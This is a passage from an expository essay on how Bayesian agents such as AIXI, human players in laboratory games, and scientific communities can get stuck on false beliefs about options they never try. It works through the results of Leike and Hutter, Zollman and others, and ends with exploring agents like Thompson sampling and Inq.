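The first term is the reward AIXI expects from its own policy, and the second is the reward that policy will actually earn on average. This result, called *on-policy convergence*, resembles the limit on prediction mistakes because AIXI observes the sequence of results from its own actions and gives the true environment some weight from the start.

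Leike points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that an agent generally does not learn the value of actions it doesn't take, although it would need those values to be confident that its policy is best. If AIXI earns 0.3 per period, it will eventually know this, but it may still believe that another action would earn 0.1 when that action would really earn 1.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2010 proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI is not *asymptotically optimal* in every computable environment. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does about as well as any agent could from the position it has reached.

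A simple case shows how AIXI can fail. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 1/2 in every period, and a second action has given 0 every time AIXI tried it. The second action might start giving 1 in some later period. There is a program for every such starting period, but the weights of all programs add up to at most 1, so the total weight of the programs that start after period T shrinks towards zero as T grows. Eventually this weight is too small to justify giving up 1/2 for another trial, and AIXI stops trying the second action for good. AIXI has not ruled out an environment in which the second action starts giving 1 in the period after its last trial. In that environment, AIXI loses 1/2 per period forever and never observes anything unexpected.

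The problem extends beyond AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) restates a theorem of Tor Lattimore and Hutter about deterministic policies, which never choose at random. For any fixed distance less than 1/4, no such policy can guarantee that its value will eventually stay within that distance of the best possible value in every computable environment. Some agents with added exploration meet a weaker standard, which requires only that the gap vanish on average over time, but AIXI does not.

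### The dogmatic prior

In Orseau's result, AIXI goes wrong in some environments. Leike and Hutter proved that with an unlucky choice of universal prior, it can do badly almost everywhere. Their theorem starts with any policy π that a program can carry out, such as "always pull the left lever", and any small positive number e. They then construct an environment ν with two rules:

- While the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture ξ.
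- From the agent's first departure from π onwards, ν pays 0 in every period.

The new prior combines this environment with the old mixture:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{e}{2}\,\xi$$

Every computable environment keeps at least e/2 of its former weight, so the prior still gives each one a positive weight and counts as universal. The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition allows. Leike and Hutter call this prior the *dogmatic prior* because it makes AIXI stick to whatever policy the designer picked.

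Now suppose AIXI has followed π through some history h. Since ν copies ξ along that history, both give it the same probability, and the posterior probability of ν is

$$\frac{\frac12\,\nu(h)}{\frac12\,\nu(h)+\frac e2\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+e}$$

This number doesn't depend on h, because the likelihood ratio is 1 in every period, as it was for the family that drew only from the near well.

AIXI then compares its options. If it keeps to π, ν and ξ agree about what will happen, so the value is the ordinary one, V(π, h). If it departs, ν pays 0, and ξ can offer at most 1:

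$$V(\text{depart})\le\frac{1}{1+e}\times 0+\frac{e}{1+e}\times 1=\frac{e}{1+e}<e$$

As long as V(π, h) is greater than e, following π is the only optimal choice.

With e = 0.001, the posterior probability of ν is 1/1.001, or about 0.999, and departing is worth at most 0.000999. Suppose the left lever pays 0.3 in every period and the right lever pays 1. AIXI soon correctly predicts the left lever's payoff, which is about 300 times the most it expects from the right lever, so it never pulls the right one. After a million periods, the comparison is unchanged, and AIXI has received 700,000 fewer units of reward than the right lever would have paid. Making AIXI more patient doesn't help, because the inequality doesn't depend on the discount factor. AIXI expects a single departure to lose it every later reward.

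The same bias would hardly affect a predictor. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a computer rigged in this way with e = 0.001 needs only a 10-bit translator to run the ordinary computer's programs. Those 10 bits raise the limit on a passive predictor's mistakes by ten.

### How badly an optimal agent can do

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. If the dogmatic policy gets every third bit right, AIXI earns 1/3 on average, less than it would by tossing a coin. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any action with an average reward above zero.

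AIXI may stop following π if its rewards are very low, because it then has little to lose. But if AIXI has a finite lifetime, the designer can prevent this by choosing a small enough e. The ordinary mixture always contains some environments in which following π will bring reward later, so V(π, h) is always above zero. Only finitely many histories are possible in a finite lifetime, so some positive e is below V(π, h) for all of them. A universal prior with that e makes AIXI follow π for its whole life, even if it never receives any reward, and such a prior exists for every policy.

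Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent with a lifetime of m periods. Each program for the rigged computer begins with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's m actions before the environment receives them. Averaged over all possible scramblings, every action has the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

These constructions undermine the main arguments that AIXI is optimal. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. If the measure uses AIXI's own prior, AIXI gets the highest score by definition. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different universal prior. An agent that does nothing can also score close to the maximum if the measure uses the right prior.

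Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any two different policies, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that makes the first policy's choice where they differ, and 0 forever to an agent that makes the second's. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence that depends on the choice of computer.

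Later work accepts this conclusion. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of a prior that keeps AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI from rewards to other goals, notes how hard it is to prove objective guarantees for agents meant to succeed in so many environments. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, claim only that no agent has a higher expected reward *under AIXI's prior*, which is true even of the dogmatic AIXI that pulls the left lever.

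### Two exceptions

The theorem extends beyond AIXI and simplicity priors. Leike and Hutter explain that a Bayesian agent with almost any broad set of hypotheses can have a dogmatic prior if the designer can weight the hypotheses freely. They mention two exceptions.

An agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at predicting sequences. With the policy that gets every third bit right, a far-sighted agent keeps to the policy because it expects an average reward of 1/3 in the long run. A one-period agent eventually foresees that the policy's next guess will be wrong and therefore worth almost nothing. Even a 0.000999 chance of a reward is then better, so the agent departs from the policy, receives a reward of 1 and learns that departing is harmless. But if the task is to choose a lever and the left one gives 0.3 every time, a one-period agent stays with it, because 0.3 is always more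 than the 0.000999 it expects from departing.

The other exception is an agent that knows it can always recover. In an *ergodic* Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can get from any state to any other. No such environment contains a trap, so an agent that considers only these environments gives no weight to ν. If the agent also looks further ahead as it gets older, a Bayesian policy eventually becomes as good as the best one.

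An ordinary discount factor keeps an agent's horizon fixed. With a factor of 0.99, half of the weight on future rewards always falls within the next 69 periods. If the agent weights the reward in period t by 1/t², its horizon grows with age. Half of the remaining weight falls within roughly the next 100 periods when the agent is 100 periods old, and within roughly the next 1,000 when it is 1,000 periods old. If a trial loses a fixed amount, that loss therefore becomes smaller relative to what the agent could gain from the trial.

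### Is the rigged computer too strange to matter?

Leike and Hutter themselves call their rigged computers unnatural. With an ordinary computer, a program that gives a reward of 0 after every departure is about as long as one that gives a reward of 1, since only a single number differs. The two possibilities would roughly cancel. If each has probability 0.1, and departing is otherwise worth 0.4, the value of departing is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42, so together they make the agent slightly more willing to explore.

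This is a good reason to doubt that a typical programming language would produce a dogmatic prior, and the theorem doesn't show that one would. But two programs that are "about as long" can still get very different weights. If the punishing program is ten bits shorter than the rewarding one, it gets 1,024 times the weight. To rule this out, someone would have to say which computers are natural.

Müller tried to identify the natural universal computers by comparing how easily computers imitate one another. The rigged computer that favours s can imitate an ordinary one with a single extra bit, while an ordinary computer needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. Müller therefore imagined a random walk among universal computers, in which each step feeds the current computer a random bit and moves to the computer it then imitates. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies,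 the computers it visited most often would be the natural ones.

The random walk between computers does not always settle into stable frequencies. Müller constructed an endless chain of computers, each of which imitates the next with a probability that rises quickly towards 1, so the walk may wander along the chain and never return. Stable frequencies exist for some restricted sets of computers, but for each such set there is another that works just as well, in which every computer's outputs have new names. Müller concludes that any attempt to find a natural computer must fail, because nothing in the mathematics favours one naming over another. A renaming that swaps high and low rewards after a departure would turn a program that punishes the departure into one that rewards it.

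Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators in both directions between the chosen computer and some reference computer. This would rule out a computer rigged to favour a million random bits, but probably not a dogmatic prior for a simple policy. For such a prior, one translator takes 10 bits when e = 0.001, and the other must describe little more than the reference computer, the policy and e. Someone would also still have to choose the reference computer.

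Even a prior that nobody has rigged might include punishments. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* examines the computer scientist Paul Christiano's suggestion that a short program could describe a universe in which intelligent beings evolve and simulate other worlds. These beings might interfere with a simulation just after an important decision, to influence anyone who suspects they are being simulated. The program wouldn't have to spell out the punishments, because they would follow from running it.

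The essay finds no obvious logical flaw in this argument, but its guess is that the universal prior is probably harmless in practice. One reason is that the important moments would need short descriptions. Only 1,023 programs are shorter than ten bits, so at most about one in a thousand of the first million periods can have a description that short. As such moments become rarer and pass without interference, the agent should gradually stop expecting it, though this could take many years. But the agent has to see some of those moments pass to learn this, so it would get no such evidence about a punishment reserved for an action it never takes.

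### Would training remove the bias?

A designer could take over the agent's controls for a while and make it try other actions, since AIXI can learn from an action no matter who chose it. In the example with two levers, a single forced pull of the right lever would be enough. It would yield 1, which is impossible under ν, so the probability of ν would drop from 0.999 to zero.

But for any training period that ends at a known time T, there is a dogmatic prior that the training cannot correct. Suppose ν copies the ordinary mixture ξ until T, whatever the agent does, and gives reward 0 after any later departure from π. Training then cannot distinguish ν from ξ, so the agent still gives ν a weight of 0.999 when training ends. Under an unrigged prior, ν gets less weight because its program must specify when the punishments begin. Specifying an arbitrary time of around a million takes about 20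 bits, which divides the weight by about a million. But "after the trainer leaves" may have a much shorter description than an arbitrary time.

Training, too, can only teach an agent about actions that someone is willing to take. The trainers must decide whether an action is worth trying, just as the agent would, so if they share its mistaken belief that the action would be disastrous, they will leave it out.

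Some agents can use such training better than others. Kim and Lee design an agent called AIQI that predicts its own future rewards directly instead of modeling its environment. It chooses the action with the highest predicted reward and occasionally acts at random. Under one technical assumption about its predictor, it comes as close to optimal in the long run as the designer wants.

However, AIQI can go wrong if it learns from the results of somebody else's policy. Suppose a trainer always follows a promising first move with a bad second one. AIQI learns that the first move leads to low rewards, because it did when the trainer made it. AIXI instead models the environment, so it can work out what would happen if it followed the first move with a better one. Hutter proved that AIXI will eventually make the best use of somebody else's record if some policy could do so in every environment under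 consideration. Leike and Hutter note that no policy could do so if every computable environment is under consideration.

### A better prior or more exploration?

How much an agent should explore depends on what it has reason to believe, so a rule forcing the dogmatic agent to explore may not help. Suppose two theories of a reactor fit every reading so far, and an experiment could tell them apart but would destroy the reactor if the second theory is true. Engineers might reasonably run the experiment if that theory has a probability of one in a billion, but not if the probability is one in three. An agent required to try every action sooner or later would run it in both cases. Leike and Hutter acknowledge this problem with an exploring agent that Lattimore designed, which must take actions it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

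On this view, the fault is in the prior. An agent with sensible probabilities will explore when it should, and a different bad prior could just as easily make it explore too much. This is right about the dogmatic agent, whose only mistake is the 0.999. But the view doesn't include a way to choose a better number. Preferring simple hypotheses doesn't provide one either, because the rigged prior also favors simple hypotheses when simplicity is measured on the rigged computer.

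Genewein and colleagues mention two ways to improve the prior. A designer could restrict the agent to certain kinds of environment, such as those without traps, but would then have to know that the real environment is one of them. Or the designer could train a predictor on a lot of data from environments of interest so that it learns their usual patterns. Genewein and colleagues note that training a large language model on internet text can be seen as a limited version of this. Such data can help with an action the agent has never taken if people have taken it, or something like it, and recorded what happened.

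### When simplicity justifies skipping a trial

In Russell's example of throwing oneself off a roof, the hypothesis that gravitation holds everywhere except at that roof needs extra words to describe the exception. If the exception adds k bits, the odds against it are about 2ᵏ to 1. Suppose a trial would gain G if the exception is real and lose C if it isn't. The trial is then worthwhile only when

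$$\frac{G}{C}>2^k$$

If an exception takes 20 bits to describe, the possible gain must be more than a million times the possible loss to justify the action, and stepping off the roof falls far short of that.

For the family with two wells, the exception is much shorter. "Both wells are sound" is a little simpler than "the near well is sound and the far one is fouled", but the difference could be as small as three bits. That gives odds of 8 to 1 that both are sound, close to the 9 to 1 the family started with. At those odds, it is worth walking to the far well and testing it with a paper strip. The same applies to a doctor who wonders whether a drug that works in adults will work in children, because "except in children" is a short exception, and biology has many such exceptions.

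The number of bits needed to describe a hypothesis also depends on the language, as Goodman's example of "grue" showed. Suppose translating between two languages can change the length of any description by up to c bits. A hypothesis that is k bits shorter than another in one language is then certain to be shorter in the other only if k is more than 2c. A translator between real programming languages can take thousands of bits, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an exception that adds 20 bits in one language will add any in another. In practice, people have to judge whether an exception would still look contrived in any language they have reason to use.

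A simple hypothesis can also pass that test and still be false, as mirror symmetry was for beta decay. Gravitation is a more reliable basis for predicting what happens at the roof because the same short law also accounts for cannonballs, tides and planets. Each new kind of case has eliminated rival laws, so most of the remaining hypotheses that predict something different at the roof make a special exception for it.

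## Do people and research communities get stuck on false beliefs about untried options?

Psychologists have watched people in laboratory games give up on good options, much as the shop owner in the model abandons the better price after an unlucky run of refusals. Philosophers and economists have asked whether a whole community can do the same even when its members share everything they learn.

### The hot stove effect

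Suppose 100 people try a café where 60% of the meals are good, and anyone whose first meal is bad never goes back. About 40 of them leave with a low opinion and never find out that they were unlucky. The rest keep going back and learn the true rate, so nobody ends up overrating the café.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They proposed it as another explanation for why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. An option whose results vary is more likely to start badly than a steady one that is equally good on average. People who repeat what has worked will therefore drift away from variable options, even if they don't mind risk.

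Denrell later showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains if people only choose a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it. Even among Bayesian learners, most end up underestimating an option. This doesn't make them irrational. If their prior is right about how often options are good, their estimates are correct on average, so fewer but larger overestimates must balance the underestimates.

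Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, note that the simplest form of the effect, with a single unpredictable option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. Better evidence comes from games in which players must learn about many options at once.

### Beans that players never ate

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, had students play a computer game called BeanFest. Beans that varied in shape and number of speckles appeared one at a time, and the player decided whether to eat each one. A good bean raised the player's energy by 10 and a bad one lowered it by 10, but players saw a bean's effect only if they ate it. After seeing 36 beans three times each, 88 students sorted beans into good and bad. They were right about 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones.

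In the original game, players who wrongly thought a bean was good found out when they ate it, but those who wrongly thought a bean was bad refused it and so did not discover their mistake. Fazio and colleagues also tested whether bad experiences were just more memorable, by running a version in which half the players learned what each refused bean would have done. Those players recognised good and bad beans about equally well, so memory was not the cause.

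The stakes affected how much players explored. When a good bean gained 10 points and a bad one lost 2, players accepted 73% of the beans. When a good bean gained 2 and a bad one lost 10, they accepted 63% and were worse at recognising good beans relative to bad ones.

In the last experiment, 75 students first read notes supposedly written by two earlier players. In the first note, a successful player advised them either to eat round beans with few speckles or to avoid them. In the second, another player said they had followed this advice and found it very helpful. For some students the advice was false. Those who wrongly expected good beans ate some, and by the fourth such bean they were refusing them as often as students who had received a true warning. Most of those who wrongly expected bad beans kept refusing them throughout the game.

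The second player's support added little evidence when the advice was to avoid the beans. Someone who followed that advice never ate one, so their success was no evidence that the beans were bad. A warning can therefore pass from person to person without anyone testing it.

### Learning traps

People may also avoid things that have never harmed them because those things resemble something that did. In a 2015 experiment, Rich and Gureckis asked 101 people to play beekeepers. On each turn, a player saw a bee from a new hive and decided whether to harvest honey there. A quarter of the bees were dangerous, and these all shared two features, such as six legs and a striped body. After a few stings, a player might conclude that all six-legged bees were dangerous, avoid the spotted ones too, and never discover that those were friendly.

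In a final test, players who had seen results only for the hives they harvested made the right choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for players who had seen every result. In a computer simulation of the task, the trap disappeared if the learner never narrowed its attention to particular features. It also disappeared if the learner received the same number of results for randomly selected bees, which suggests that the problem was which bees the learner chose rather than how many results it saw.

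Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, confirmed in a series of experiments that the trap occurs and tried to free people from it. According to Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, the attempts included giving each bee its own distinctive features, making the results partly random, and hiding some features. These changes either left the trap as common as before or made people worse at learning in general.

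Li, Gureckis and Hayes had more success by reversing the payoffs (*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, 2021). In the usual game, players gain a point for harvesting from twelve of the sixteen kinds of bee and lose three points for harvesting from the other four. In the reversed game, they lose a point for twelve kinds and gain three for the other four. Among players who saw only the results of their own harvests, the odds of learning the full rule rather than a one-feature rule were about eight times as high in the reversed game.

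Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses make people pay more attention, but the structure of the game is a simpler explanation. In the usual game, players who judge by one feature avoid some friendly bees and get no feedback about them. In the reversed game, the same kind of rule leads players to harvest from some dangerous bees, so they keep getting stung until they correct the rule.

Young children seem to fall into the trap less often. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, used a similar game in which players decided whether to put patterned blocks on a machine. Three-quarters of the blocks won the player a star or sticker, and the rest lost two. Only 10% of 42 adults worked out the full rule, compared with 70% of 64 children aged four to seven. The comparison is unfair to the adults, because Liquin and Gopnik had excluded 31 other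 children whose final answers contradicted their own observations. In a third study they treated both ages alike, and children still explored and learned more.

The children were no less likely than the adults to expect a block to lose them stickers if it resembled one that already had, but they were more willing to try it. The evidence they gathered accounted for much of the difference in learning between the two groups. When Liquin and Gopnik gave each group the sort of evidence the other had gathered, each group learned as the other had.

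### Were the players wrong to stop?

The children's knowledge did not help them earn more than the adults, because they lost about as much by exploring as the adults lost by not knowing the full rule. The children finished the first game with an average of 9.4 stickers, and the adults finished with 9.6 stars. A player who knew the full rule from the start would have finished with 16, and one who followed a one-feature rule perfectly would have had 12.

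Whether a player should test an avoided option depends on how many chances remain to use what the test reveals. Suppose one test shows whether the option is good. If it is, the player gains g on each of the k occasions when it will still appear, including the test. If it is bad, the player loses l once. With p as the probability that it is good, the test is worthwhile when

$$p\,gk>(1-p)\,l,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{l}{l+gk}$$

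| Avoided option | Gain g | Loss l | Appearances left k | Test it if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans that earlier players advised against | 10 | 10 | 15 | 0.06 |
| Friendly bees, with six of Li and colleagues' eight rounds left | 1 | 3 | 24 | 0.11 |
| Blocks, with three of four rounds left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |

In the block game, an adult who gave an avoided block a 30% chance of being good was right to leave it alone, even though the adult ended up with a false belief. Children who shared that estimate and tried the block anyway gave up stickers for knowledge they would hardly use in the game, though a habit of exploring may help them over a lifetime.

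In the bee game, by contrast, a player would have to be about 89% sure that the untried bees sting to justify avoiding them, and a few stings from a different kind of bee hardly support such confidence. Many players probably never considered testing them. If they had stopped noticing whether a bee was striped or spotted, they would not have realised that any kind was untried.

To justify never testing the warning, the BeanFest players would have needed to be about 94% sure that it was true. The real threshold for testing was somewhat higher than a 0.06 chance that the warning was false, because energy above 100 was wasted and a player couldn't be certain that all the round beans had the same effect. Refusing the first few beans was therefore understandable, since a successful player had advised it. But a player with any real doubt should have eaten one early, when there was most time to benefit.

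### Learning from people who choose differently

Outside the laboratory, people can often see what others do. To test whether this helps, Hayes and colleagues had 174 adults play the bee game and then watch a simulated player's choices, but not the results. Of the people who had fallen into the trap, nearly 40% found the full rule after watching a simulated player who followed it. Among those who watched a player with the same false rule as their own, 93% kept it. In a second experiment, even watching a player follow a *different* false rule helped some people escape, presumably because it drew their attention to bees they had been avoiding.

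People who already knew the full rule didn't copy a player who used a simpler one. But people whose choices had followed no clear rule often did, and 48% of those who watched a player with a one-feature rule ended up in the trap. People already in the trap escaped only by watching someone who still chose bees they had given up on. A community that shares all its evidence may have nobody left who still chooses the options the others have given up on.

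### Scientists who share everything

The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored this possibility in papers published in 2007 and 2010, using a model devised by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In the simplest version, scientists choose between an established method, which they know succeeds half the time, and a new one, which is either better or worse. In each round, scientists who think the new method is probably better try it. The rest use the established method, so their own results provide no evidence about the new one. Everyone then updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If at some point nobody thinks the new method is probably better, nobody will ever try it again.

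Zollman simulated communities of scientists with different patterns of contact. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the community reached agreement sooner, but it settled on the worse method more often than a community in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours.

A small example shows why. Suppose the new method succeeds either two-thirds or one-third of the time, so each success doubles the odds that it is the better method and each failure halves them. Three scientists start with odds of 8:1, 4:1 and 2:1 in its favour, and each gives up when the odds fall to even. The new method is in fact better. The chance that failures will ever outnumber successes by k is then

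$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^k$$

If the scientists share each result as it arrives, the whole community gives up once failures lead by three, which happens with probability 1/8. If they work separately, the first gives up with probability 1/8, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2. These events are independent, so all three give up with probability 1/64. If they pool their results after a long separation, anyone still using the new method will have enough successes to convince the others.

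But while the scientists remain separated, on average about 29% of them end up using the worse method, compared with 12.5% if they share everything. Zollman also found that a community in full contact can do well if its members start with strong and differing opinions, because some keep testing the new method after others have given up. But if they are both stubborn and poorly connected, the disagreement can last too long.

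### Does this happen in real science?

In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings. They found that limiting communication helped only when learning was hard because there were few scientists, few trials per round and little difference between the two methods. Otherwise, nearly every community found the better method, and communication only sped this up.

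The three scientists illustrate the objection. If each runs ten trials before they share their results, the chance that the whole community gives up falls from 12.5% to below 1%, because thirty trials are much less likely to mislead than three. Limiting communication can then reduce that chance by less than one percentage point.

This greatly narrows Zollman's conclusion, but hard cases exist. Many medical treatments differ only slightly, and only a few teams can afford to compare them. The model still shows that a community can stop testing a good idea after a short run of bad luck, and that some lasting disagreement protects against this. It does not show that scientists in general should share less.

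Zollman's main historical example is the stomach ulcer. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and concluded that earlier sightings were due to contamination. According to Zollman, Palmer's report persuaded researchers to abandon the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and to concentrate on stomach acid. In the early 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall in Australia identified the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. It causes many ulcers, and antibiotics can cure them.

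The case fits the model poorly. Palmer had not used the silver stain that makes the bacterium easy to see, so the problem was his method, not an unlucky sample. Examining another thousand patients the same way would have taught researchers almost nothing. The timing is also doubtful. In 2021 Bartosz Radomski, Dunja Šešelja and Kim Naumann analysed papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial explanation. They concluded that the case does not show harm from too much communication.

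Too little communication may even have prolonged the mistake. From the late 1950s, the Greek doctor John Lykoudis treated many ulcer patients with antibiotics but could not get the results published in a medical journal. Most of the profession did not know the treatment had been tried. Still, whatever first made researchers stop looking for bacteria, a false belief about them lasted for decades while hardly anyone looked.

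### When each newcomer makes several choices

Zollman's scientists think only about the next round. If they planned further ahead, they would have a reason to test the new method for their own benefit, and the community might learn from these tests. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, examine whether these tests are enough.

In their model, people arrive one after another, and each makes m choices between two options before leaving. Each option has an unknown probability of success that is the same for everyone. Each newcomer sees all earlier results and uses Bayes' rule, with a beta prior for each option, to plan the m choices that are best for themselves. Each choice takes a little effort, and people may skip a turn, so nobody explores without something to gain.

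Suppose tourists each spend three evenings in a town with two restaurants. The old one has a long record of pleasing 55% of its diners. The new one pleases 80%, but it has no record yet, so tourists begin by treating every success rate as equally likely and give its first meal a 50% chance of being good. Tourists with only one evening would never try it. With three evenings, the best plan is to try it on the first. They can then expect about 1.73 good meals on average, compared with 1.65 if they eat only at the old restaurant.

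If that first meal is bad, the estimated chance of a good one falls to a third. The next tourist can then expect only about 1.43 good meals from any plan that includes another visit, so neither this tourist nor any later one goes back. There is therefore at least a 20% chance that tourists will abandon the better restaurant forever. Longer visits still help, because tourists staying one evening would certainly have missed it.

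Banihashem and colleagues prove that this can happen whatever the beta priors are, provided one option looks better at the start. Let the less promising option have the prior Beta(α, β). For any fixed m of at least 2, and a small enough cost of effort, there is a probability of at least qᵐ that this option is really better by some fixed margin and that the whole population, however large it grows, chooses it no more than N times, where

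$$N=1+\left\lfloor\frac{(m-1)\beta}{\alpha}\right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and q is a positive number that depends only on the priors. The result holds whether people care about their total number of successes, about having at least one, or about having no failures. More generally, it holds for any fixed way of scoring the m results in which order doesn't matter, replacing a failure with a success never lowers the score, and m successes score higher than m failures.

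The proof considers what happens if the less promising option fails on its first N trials. Its estimated success rate is then so low that even m − 1 successes in a row would not bring it back to its starting value:

$$\frac{\alpha+m-1}{\alpha+\beta+N+m-1}<\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

For the new restaurant, α = β = 1 and m = 3, so N = 3. After three bad meals, the estimate is 20%, and two good meals would then raise it only to 43%. As long as the other option's results stay close to what people expected, no newcomer has enough choices left to benefit from a recovery. Banihashem and colleagues show that these events can occur together even when the neglected option is better. The population's expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of newcomers if the burden of effort is small enough.

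The theorem gives little indication of how often this happens. The guaranteed probability qᵐ shrinks quickly as m increases, and how fast the true probability shrinks is an open question. The theorem also assumes that everyone can see the full record, as on a review site.

Each tourist in the example acts reasonably, because another test would probably spoil one of three evenings and mostly benefit strangers. A population can escape a false belief if its members lose nothing by exploring. Suppose people have to make all m choices, want only one success, and choose at random when they don't care about the outcome. Anyone who succeeds on the first try will then make the remaining choices at random, and will sometimes pick the neglected option.

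## How much exploration guarantees learning, and what does it cost?

The tourists would have discovered the better restaurant if somebody had made each of them eat there once. A designer can likewise make an artificial agent explore even when it doesn't expect a trial to be worthwhile. With enough exploration, the agent is certain to learn eventually to act well in any environment that a program can describe. But in a dangerous environment, the same exploration will eventually destroy or cripple the agent.

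Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of this guarantee. Suppose an agent with policy π has reached history hₜ in environment μ, and let V* be the highest value that any policy could have from there. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\to 0$$

with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over all periods so far shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent can go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a smaller and smaller share of its time.

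Both definitions compare the agent with what is still possible from its current position. An agent that walks into a trap therefore counts as optimal afterwards, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter regret this but think it is probably unavoidable.

### Three agents that keep exploring

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is the oldest of the three methods. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent and the best policy shrinks to zero.

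Leike's explanation is that the true hypothesis never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps drawing it, or one like it, and then acts well. If the agent draws a hypothesis that predicts too much reward, it gets less than predicted and learns. A hypothesis that predicts too little may be right about everything the agent sees while acting on it, like the decoys that trap a greedy agent. But the agent discovers the mistake when it draws a better hypothesis and gets more reward than the bad one predicted.

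This can lose a lot of reward. In an example based on one of Leike's, a familiar lever gives a reward of 0.99 in every period. One of 100 untried levers gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Under every hypothesis some untried lever is the best, so Thompson sampling tries them until it finds the right one, which takes about 50 pulls on average. Each failure loses 0.99, while success gains only 0.01 per period, so the agent needs nearly 5,000 periods to make up the loss. A Bayesian agent that plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.99 would pull the familiar lever forever.

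The other two methods measure how much the agent expects to learn. The *information gain* from a piece of evidence e is

$$\sum_i P(H_i\mid e)\,\log_2\frac{P(H_i\mid e)}{P(H_i)}$$

which is zero if e leaves every probability unchanged. For the family with two wells, the paper strip has an expected gain of about 0.30 bits, and another bucket from the near well has a gain of zero. Since the family is already 90% sure that the far well is sound, no series of tests can have an expected gain of more than 0.47 bits in total.

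BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter designed later, explores whenever the most informative plan has an expected information gain above a threshold. It then follows that plan for its whole horizon, the stretch of future it takes into account. The threshold falls over time, so the agent never stops exploring for good, but exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time because its prior contains only finite uncertainty. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than the time it has been running. Unlike Thompson sampling, it also tries actions that would not be best under any hypothesis.

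Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, plans "expeditions" of every length, each designed to teach it as much as possible. In each period, the chance that it takes the next step of an expedition is proportional to the expedition's expected information gain, up to a cap. As Inq learns, the expected gains shrink to zero, so its chance of exploring does too. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that Inq is strongly optimal if its horizon stays bounded, as it does with an ordinary discount factor. They describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, although Leike's thesis had left that question open.

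### How randomness gets round the impossibility proof

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in every computable environment. Inq's guarantee is consistent with this theorem because Inq chooses partly at random.

The proof begins with an environment where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent's value must approach 1/2 there. If its discount factor is 0.99, the next 29 periods carry about a quarter of the weight it gives to the future. Its value is therefore at most 3/8 whenever it is about to choose down 29 times in a row, so after some period T it must never do so. Lattimore and Hutter then construct a second environment, identical except that, after T, choosing down 29 times in a row unlocks a reward of 1 for each further down. The agent never does this, so it never sees a difference between the two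 environments and never gets more than 1/2, when it could get about 3/4.

An agent that decides at random in each period can avoid this contradiction. At the start of a long run of downs, it is still unlikely to finish the run, so its value stays close to 1/2. But it can finish such runs infinitely often if its chance of exploring falls slowly enough. For a single step, a probability of 1/t in period t suffices. Such an agent explores on average about 14 times in its first million periods and about 21 times in its first billion, and it never stops exploring.

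Long experiments require far more patience. Inq's chance of taking any one step of a particular expedition of m steps is at most

$$\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

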